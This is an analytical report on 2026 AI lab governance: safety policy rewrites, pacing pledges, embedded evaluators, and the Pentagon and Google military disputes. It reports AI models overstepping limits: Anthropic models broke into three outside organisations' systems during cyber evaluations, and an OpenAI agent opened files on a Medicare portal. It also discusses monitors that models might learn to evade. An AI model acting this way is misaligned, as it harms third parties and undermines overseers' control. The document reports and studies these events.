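Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped. Some of the strongest safeguards, such as protection against theft by a hostile state, might be more than any single company could achieve. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them.

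Defenders of the change added that Risk Reports and outside reviews would do more than a unilateral pause to prepare the way for regulation. They also thought that companies should not decide how much risk society takes.

The argument about measurement reflects experience. A rule that requires a company to stop at a threshold works badly if nobody can tell where the threshold is, and Anthropic could learn this only by testing models. The argument about competition is different, because Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and the obvious value of a unilateral promise was that it would hold even if they did not stop. Nothing that happened between then and the promise's removal showed that a pause would protect nobody. But Anthropic had more to lose from a pause now that it was one of the leaders of a much larger industry.

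The timing also looks bad. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June because of the dangers. The company removed the promise in the same month that it began holding back a model it considered too risky to release. The promise was written for a situation very much like this one, though there is no public evidence that Mythos would have forced a pause under the old rules.

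Anthropic's handling of Mythos counts in its favour. Amodei estimated that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic gave up more for safety after it removed the promise than it is known to have given up while the promise was in force. In the week of the rewrite, it was also risking government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms for military use, so a general loss of nerve is a poor explanation for the promise's removal.

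Anthropic therefore applied what it had learnt about thresholds by replacing them with more informative reports, but it retreated from its promise to pause. The new condition rules out very little, since Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and a company under pressure from rivals will usually conclude that it doesn't. The blog Tech Trenches made the same complaint, of "a pledge that never has to be kept", about another Anthropic pledge, made in June 2026, to slow down only if all its rivals did.

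The Trust did not prevent any of this. The board had to consult the trustees about changes to the policy, so the trustees either agreed to the removal of Anthropic's best-known safety commitment or lacked the power to stop it.

### Three breaches and the pauses that followed

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations test how well a model can hack by having it attack a practice target. Anthropic had run them since February 2025, often with partner companies that supplied the test environments. Most of these environments have no internet connection, and Anthropic tells the model so. In the three cases, a misconfigured environment let the model reach real systems.

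ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and the models themselves, which had shown "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which shows whether a model will break the rules instead of giving up.

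That admission is damaging for every version of the RSP, because the policy relies on Anthropic noticing a danger before release, and here the company had missed one.

Anthropic described its response on 31 August. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had stopped outside partners from running cyber evaluations on unreleased models, and had briefly stopped running its own. For several weeks, it had also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Gizmodo noted that the company gave no date for resuming external evaluations, although ITPro reported that they were resuming under new rules for partners.

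Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that engineers used the pause to build a classifier, a program that detects dangerous behaviour, for the paused environments. They designed it so that training would not reward the model for evading it, since a model penalised whenever a monitor detects such behaviour may learn to hide it. Most of the training then resumed. Some environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved classifier was ready.

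In early April, months before the disclosure, Anthropic voluntarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It wrote that this work took priority over everything else, including research where necessary.

The episode otherwise resembles what happened at OpenAI in the summer. Anthropic secured its test environments after models had escaped from them, and the public learnt of the training pause only when most of it was over. Anthropic stopped less work than OpenAI did, though its incidents were also less severe. Anthropic's old promise to pause would probably have made no difference, because it covered models that reach a dangerous level of capability, not badly configured tests.

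### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents, with the same faults but greater abilities, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

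Anthropic's chief executive thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He thinks they can learn this from today's models, so an extra year or two would be well spent. This argument is reasonable, but it makes the February rewrite harder to defend. Anthropic had a rule that could have slowed it down during the years when he thought slowing down was pointless, and removed it seven months before he decided that slowing down was necessary.

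Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law would otherwise prevent this. The third step was coordination with authoritarian states.

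Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second and third depend on others, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic will not do the rest of the pacing by itself. He also found that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Amodei had written in his essay that having AI improve AI must be "pursued very carefully, if at all".

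The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Sam Altman agreed about pacing, said it had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, and pledged that the company would match the first step. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, backed no specific policy. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The release shows how little the essay required of Anthropic in the short term, though it broke no promise, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

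### Whether the evaluators are in place

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that people from METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, had begun work with employee-like access. According to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models.

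Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Anthropic reached these terms only after negotiation. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and a source said Anthropic had since become more flexible.

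Other evaluators had much less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needed the company's approval to publish. Anthropic was at an early stage with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and was still in talks with Hugging Face.

An evaluator with excellent access can still be a weak check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR. METR also has few staff for such a large task, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is therefore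 too strong, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Still, METR would be free to say publicly that it had lost access, which would embarrass Anthropic after it had emphasised the pledge so heavily.

Two METR reports from 5 November show what deep access can achieve and its limits. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders could not have made this estimate, because it depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

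In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so readers can't check the findings. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this makes the report harder to verify. He argued in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too. He also said that METR's assessment began before the September pledge and is separate from the embedded evaluators, so it can't count as their first result.

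In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further. From her reading of the new report and the RSP, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

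Under the 2023 design, Anthropic would have had to have the matching safeguards ready or stop if a threshold was crossed. It now has to explain its reasoning in public and face an informed reviewer who disagrees. That open disagreement is valuable, and the old RSP did not guarantee it, but Anthropic still makes the decision. McCandlish promised a report on how well the company is following its policy.

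### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and on 30 November Amodei announced further measures. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

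This is close to the 2023 policy's requirement to delay training until safeguards were ready, except that Anthropic chose this delay and can end it whenever it likes. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original start date or can check when training begins. The blog still believes there was some delay, because the prospectus mentioned one of "more than a month" and a false statement there would carry legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, ten days before the listing, so the products that bring in money now arrived on time.

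Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Research on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. In the same essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommended that legislation require the whole industry to wait 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the rule grossly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the rule would delay reaching that level by twelve weeks. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first small step, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He argues that even a short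 wait keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He adds in brackets that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the 2023 promise, this one has no threshold, test schedule or responsible officer. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how Anthropic would realise it had been wrong, or why it would then stop.

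## Deference to elected governments: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic doubted its own safety leaves that decision to Anthropic. But both he and Altman have said that companies should not have the last word on AI. Deference to democratic processes is the view that elected governments and the law, rather than the company, should determine how AI is used and limited.

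A company that says it defers to elected governments may mean only that it obeys the law, as every company must, or that it wants legislation and will let the public help write its models' rules. In the broadest sense, it would let an elected government use its products for anything lawful, including things the company thinks are wrong. The Pentagon demanded this kind of deference in early 2026.

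OpenAI's early statements focused more on the public than on governments. In "Governance of superintelligence" (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds and defaults for AI systems", but admitted they did not yet know how. "Democratization" is also one of the five principles Altman published in April 2026, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

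Anthropic has mostly asked governments to regulate AI through legislation. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), its chief executive wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". He preferred a single federal standard, but supported California's SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also wrote that "there are products we will not build and risks we will not take". Anthropic therefore never promised to defer to elected governments on everything, and it had said so before its dispute with the Pentagon became public.

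### Asking the public

In May 2023 OpenAI announced "Democratic Inputs to AI", a programme of ten grants of $100,000 each for teams designing ways for the public to decide how AI systems should behave, within the limits of the law. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said from the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it reported that participants' opinions had often changed during the projects and that people without good internet access were hard to reach. It then set up a small team to develop the ideas further.

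The ten projects do not appear to have changed any deployed model directly, though a later exercise came closer. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in different countries how a model should answer difficult requests, and had compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models are meant to behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI adopted some of their views but not others.

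Anthropic has tested training a model on principles drawn from public input. Its models learn partly by criticising and revising their own answers against a "constitution", a list of written principles. For "Collective Constitutional AI" (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, what the principles should be. Participants submitted 1,127 statements on Polis, an online platform, and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own.

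Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution did as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics and showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, such as age and disability. Anthropic did not release this model as a product, but when it launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had taken one principle, on respect for disability rights, from the experiment.

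One principle in a commercial model is a small result, but few developers have achieved even that. Both companies' experiments were consultations, because staff chose the questions, decided who would be asked, and kept the right to ignore the answers. A company can learn a good deal from a consultation without giving up any control. Neither company had yet faced an elected government that wanted something the company was unwilling to provide.

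### What the Pentagon asked for

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was already a major user of Claude. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

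Anthropic gave the military looser rules than its other customers. The rules permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the rules. The Pentagon had not treated the prohibitions as a danger, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

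In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

Amodei explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that weapons that select and attack targets without a human "may prove critical for our national defense", but thought AI models were not yet reliable enough to control them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work together on improving their reliability.

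Amodei's case against domestic surveillance was mainly political. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI could assemble millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

The developer of a model usually knows better than its customers where the model fails, so Anthropic's judgement about weapons deserves some weight even from people who dislike its politics. The company has no comparable expertise in how closely a democracy should watch its citizens. Amodei also made a technical point about surveillance, telling the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, but any citizen could make his main objection.

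Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon could choose from many other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security while the second treated Claude as essential to it.

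At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments such as the Pentagon would have up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

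The formal letter that followed was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei told customers that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post in which he had called the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater".

### OpenAI's agreement

On the day of the deadline, Altman said OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI had agreed to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified network. Altman admitted the deal was "definitely rushed", according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal amid backlash* (2026). But he said he had wanted to calm the conflict between the military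 and the industry. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The parts of the contract it quotes are less absolute. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars them from directing autonomous weapons on their own, but only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. The January 2023 directive cited in the contract requires testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons.

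The first version was similarly weak on surveillance. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing legal authorities. After two days of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons", including through purchased personal data, the practice Amodei had described. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The new wording covers only intentional surveillance, so it may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching foreigners.

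OpenAI argues that its technical safeguards matter more than the contract's wording. It runs the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safety software, and security-cleared OpenAI staff take part in the work. It says fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal does not allow. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* nevertheless says the contract allows autonomous "kill chains", the steps from choosing a target to attacking it. Running the models only in the cloud doesn't fully rule this out, because a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets for weapons elsewhere. But OpenAI could at least detect such a use, whereas Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its own prohibitions.

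OpenAI also says that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws as they stand today, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The published extracts, which are only part of the contract, give a date for the weapons directive but contain no general clause to this effect.

Jeremy Lewin, a US official, wrote that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected" (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). Google later agreed to similar terms. OpenAI says it does not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. Lewin may be right about the February offer, but the ban on surveillance using purchased data came only after Anthropic was blacklisted and OpenAI's customers complained.

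Altman defended the deal by saying that he "very deeply" believed in the democratic process, and was surprised by how much debate there was over whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power, according to TechCrunch's *No one has a good plan for how AI companies should work*. In a meeting, he told staff more bluntly that they might think one military strike was good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that", according to a person familiar with the meeting cited in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026).

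Amodei agrees that the government should control military operations. He wrote on 26 February that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and on 5 March that no private company should be involved in operational decisions. His two exceptions concerned broad categories of use. Altman also sets limits. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reported his promise that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because it would violate the Constitution. Refusing to carry out surveillance that Congress had legalised and no court had struck down would not be full deference to elected government either.

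### Two courts, two answers

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. Its supporters included civil liberties groups, retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

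Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's only justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. In it, the Pentagon warned of hidden backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government was no longer pressing this claim and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

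The Pentagon's other evidence was also weak. In his memo, Pentagon official Emil Michael claimed that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role" in operations. He later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its two prohibitions if the military called to ask. That arrangement would be awkward in a war, but it was an offer to relax a rule. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

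The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the law does not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, since it had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years.

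Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do. She warned that, under the majority's reading, the government could blacklist any contractor for enforcing a lawful restriction it disliked.

The majority's reasoning also applies to OpenAI. OpenAI too trains its models to refuse some tasks, and under its agreement it keeps full control of the safety software that the Pentagon's requests pass through. If it used that control to block something the Pentagon considered lawful, it could face the same label.

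As of November 2026, Lin's ruling still blocked the designation under the first law and the related orders to other agencies, but the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

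### Who should decide

The argument for the Pentagon starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off his funds, but neither can remove Amodei. If a supplier may forbid lawful uses of its product, part of the country's defence policy depends on the conscience of an unelected executive, and the next executive's may differ. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vendor supplying something the military depends on while "reserving control" over lawful uses, since commanders need to know in advance that the product will work.

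This argument is stronger for AI than for most products because only a few companies make frontier models. OpenAI says several labs generally share its red lines. If all the frontier companies wrote those limits into their contracts, a handful of executives would have made a national rule that Congress never voted on.

The executive demanded that AI companies accept "all lawful uses", but Congress had passed no law requiring them to. The term came from a memo by an appointed official, and Trump gave his order in a social media post. Democratic government also includes legislatures that write rules and courts that check whether officials follow them, and Anthropic went to court. A company is normally free to turn down a contract. Anthropic's refusal left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier, which it did the same day, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition.

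Anthropic's position is weaker where Amodei argues that some surveillance is legal only because the law is out of date. He may be right, but that is for Congress to decide, and it may have left the practice legal on purpose. Although his argument would be a poor reason to break the law, it is a good reason to decline to sell something, because a refusal to sell changes nobody else's rights.

The Defense Production Act would have been a much harder test. The Act, passed by Congress, lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence requires, within limits that courts can enforce. If the government had used it lawfully and Anthropic had still refused, the company would have put its own judgement above the law. Amodei wrote that the threats, including the threat to invoke the Act, "do not change our position". He may have meant only that Anthropic would not sign, or that it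 would fight the order in court. The government never invoked the Act, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have obeyed.

Anthropic made a sacrifice for its stated values. It lost its Pentagon work and told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The judges were sceptical that its reputation had suffered, noting that its valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the ban. Some customers and recruits may well have admired the refusal, but Amodei could not have counted on that when Hegseth was threatening to cut Anthropic off from every US defence contractor.

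Altman can reasonably say that deferring to the government was right in itself, and he took criticism for it. But the deal also served OpenAI's commercial interest by gaining it a customer, so it is weaker evidence of the company's values.

### An order to stop, and a late report

In spring 2026 the White House also asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills. Transformer pointed out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no published threshold for doing so. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, but that would have worsened its already bad relationship with the government.

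In June the government went further and ordered Anthropic to suspend its newest models, and Anthropic complied. This answers one fear raised by the Pentagon dispute, that a company which refuses a government contract will refuse government control in general. But obeying a compulsory order shows at most respect for the law, and a company that often warns about its own models has less reason to resist an order to hold them back than an order to remove their safeguards. The suspension hurt Anthropic's business but did not require it to do anything it had called wrong.

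An OpenAI agent opened files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI delayed telling the Australian authorities. The delay came up at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026.

Every form of democratic deference depends on disclosure, even when, as here, no vote or contract is at stake. A government can't protect patients' records, question the company or change the law in response to an incident it hasn't heard about. Australians depend more than Americans on OpenAI to come forward, because they elect nobody with direct authority over how it trains its agents. A developer can have good reason to delay a public statement, since it needs some time to establish what its agent did, and announcing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it can invite further attacks. But these reasons don't justify keeping the affected government waiting, because OpenAI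 could have warned it in private.

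## Google's AI principles, from Project Maven to a classified Pentagon contract

Google accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 April 2026, two months after Anthropic refused them. In 2018, employee protests had led Google to promise not to build AI for weapons. Employees protested again in 2026 but could not stop the Pentagon contract.

### The sale of DeepMind and Project Maven

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner quotes DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as saying the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". This covered only DeepMind's technology, so the rest of Google could still work for armies.

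In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, and Google became its partner. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. The signatories warned that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in AI Business, 2018). Dozens of employees resigned, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In June 2018 Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract.

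Days later, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles. Google would not design or deploy AI for weapons or for anything else "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and anything likely to cause overall harm. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, according to Coldewey's *Google introduces 'AI principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018).

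Google never promised to avoid all military work. Pichai wrote that the company would continue working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, AFP reported in *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. Google could also have argued that Maven itself complied with the "principal purpose" wording, because software that sorts drone footage can help soldiers choose whom to attack without that being its main purpose.

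The principles cost Google some business. AI and Faith puts the Maven contract at only $9 million, but Turner says the principles also led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year. In a separate public pledge in 2018, DeepMind promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed it personally.

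### The revision of February 2025

By 2024 some employees thought Google was breaking its own rules. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. Google's Cloud business was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to governments and armed forces.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the exclusions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that there was global competition for AI leadership in a complex geopolitical landscape, and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They added that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people and built into countless products.

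A company that sells a general-purpose model can't sort its customers' work into weapons and non-weapons as easily as a company that builds a single system to order. That is a good reason to rewrite a rule about "principal purpose", but it doesn't explain why Google needed to remove the rule instead of, say, prohibiting customers from using its models to select human targets. The argument about democracies doesn't explain the removal either, since a company can help a democratic army with missile defence or logistics and still refuse other work.

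In an interview after the revision, Hassabis said that "nothing's changed about our principles". He argued that they had always required Google to weigh benefits against risks, that the benefits must "substantially outweigh" the harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there". He was partly right, because the 2018 exclusion of anything likely to cause "overall harm" also required this weighing. But his claim that nothing had changed was false, because the 2018 principles also named two things that Google would not do regardless of the benefits, and he had announced their removal himself.

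Hassabis made a better argument to his biographer, saying that it is unrealistic to fix "bright-line principles years in advance" because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. After Google refused to give DeepMind a semi-independent legal structure, he decided to earn Google executives' trust so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question arose. Turner (2026) replies in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. The lines Google drew in 2018 were bound to need correction, but once it had removed them, employees had to rely on executives' judgement in each case.

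Several hundred employees signed a petition to restore the exclusions, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*. Google did not restore them. One signatory, a DeepMind engineer in London, also distributed flyers about Google's work for the Israeli government and urged colleagues to unionise. He is suing Google for unfair dismissal. He says that after meetings with a manager, Google wrongly concluded that he had resigned. Google DeepMind disputes his account, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*.

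Google changed its principles eleven months before Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" from AI suppliers, so it can't have been trying to satisfy that demand. But when the demand came, Google could no longer cite a published rule against AI for weapons as a reason to refuse. PC Gamer's *The AI era is no longer a distant promise* noted that Google's February 2026 annual report on responsible AI still called the principles "north star standards".

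### What managers told Alex Turner

Turner worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years. In February 2026, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he began campaigning inside Google against a similar deal. His petition asking Dean to stop any contract that allowed autonomous weapons or mass surveillance gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. Dean did sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which made him the only Google executive to take a public stand.

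Turner writes that senior managers told him throughout March not to worry. They said the company's leaders cared about these issues too and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and circulated a memo predicting that Google would give in, citing its many government contracts, the antitrust cases against it and its record of complying when less was at stake.

Turner also wrote a 25-page alternative. It would bar Google from using its AI to profile people in bulk, or in any system that selects and attacks people without human control over each attack. Missile defence, logistics and much intelligence analysis would still be allowed. A seven-member body under the chief scientist would review defence contracts, and all AI staff would be told in an annual report if executives overruled it. Hassabis asked two senior policy managers to evaluate the proposal, but they passed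 Turner on to more junior staff and never gave him an answer.

Turner does not name the managers who reassured him, and he warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. He also has a grievance. Still, the managers may have been sincere, because people who have worked under a set of values for years may expect the company to follow them even after it has stopped putting the important ones in writing.

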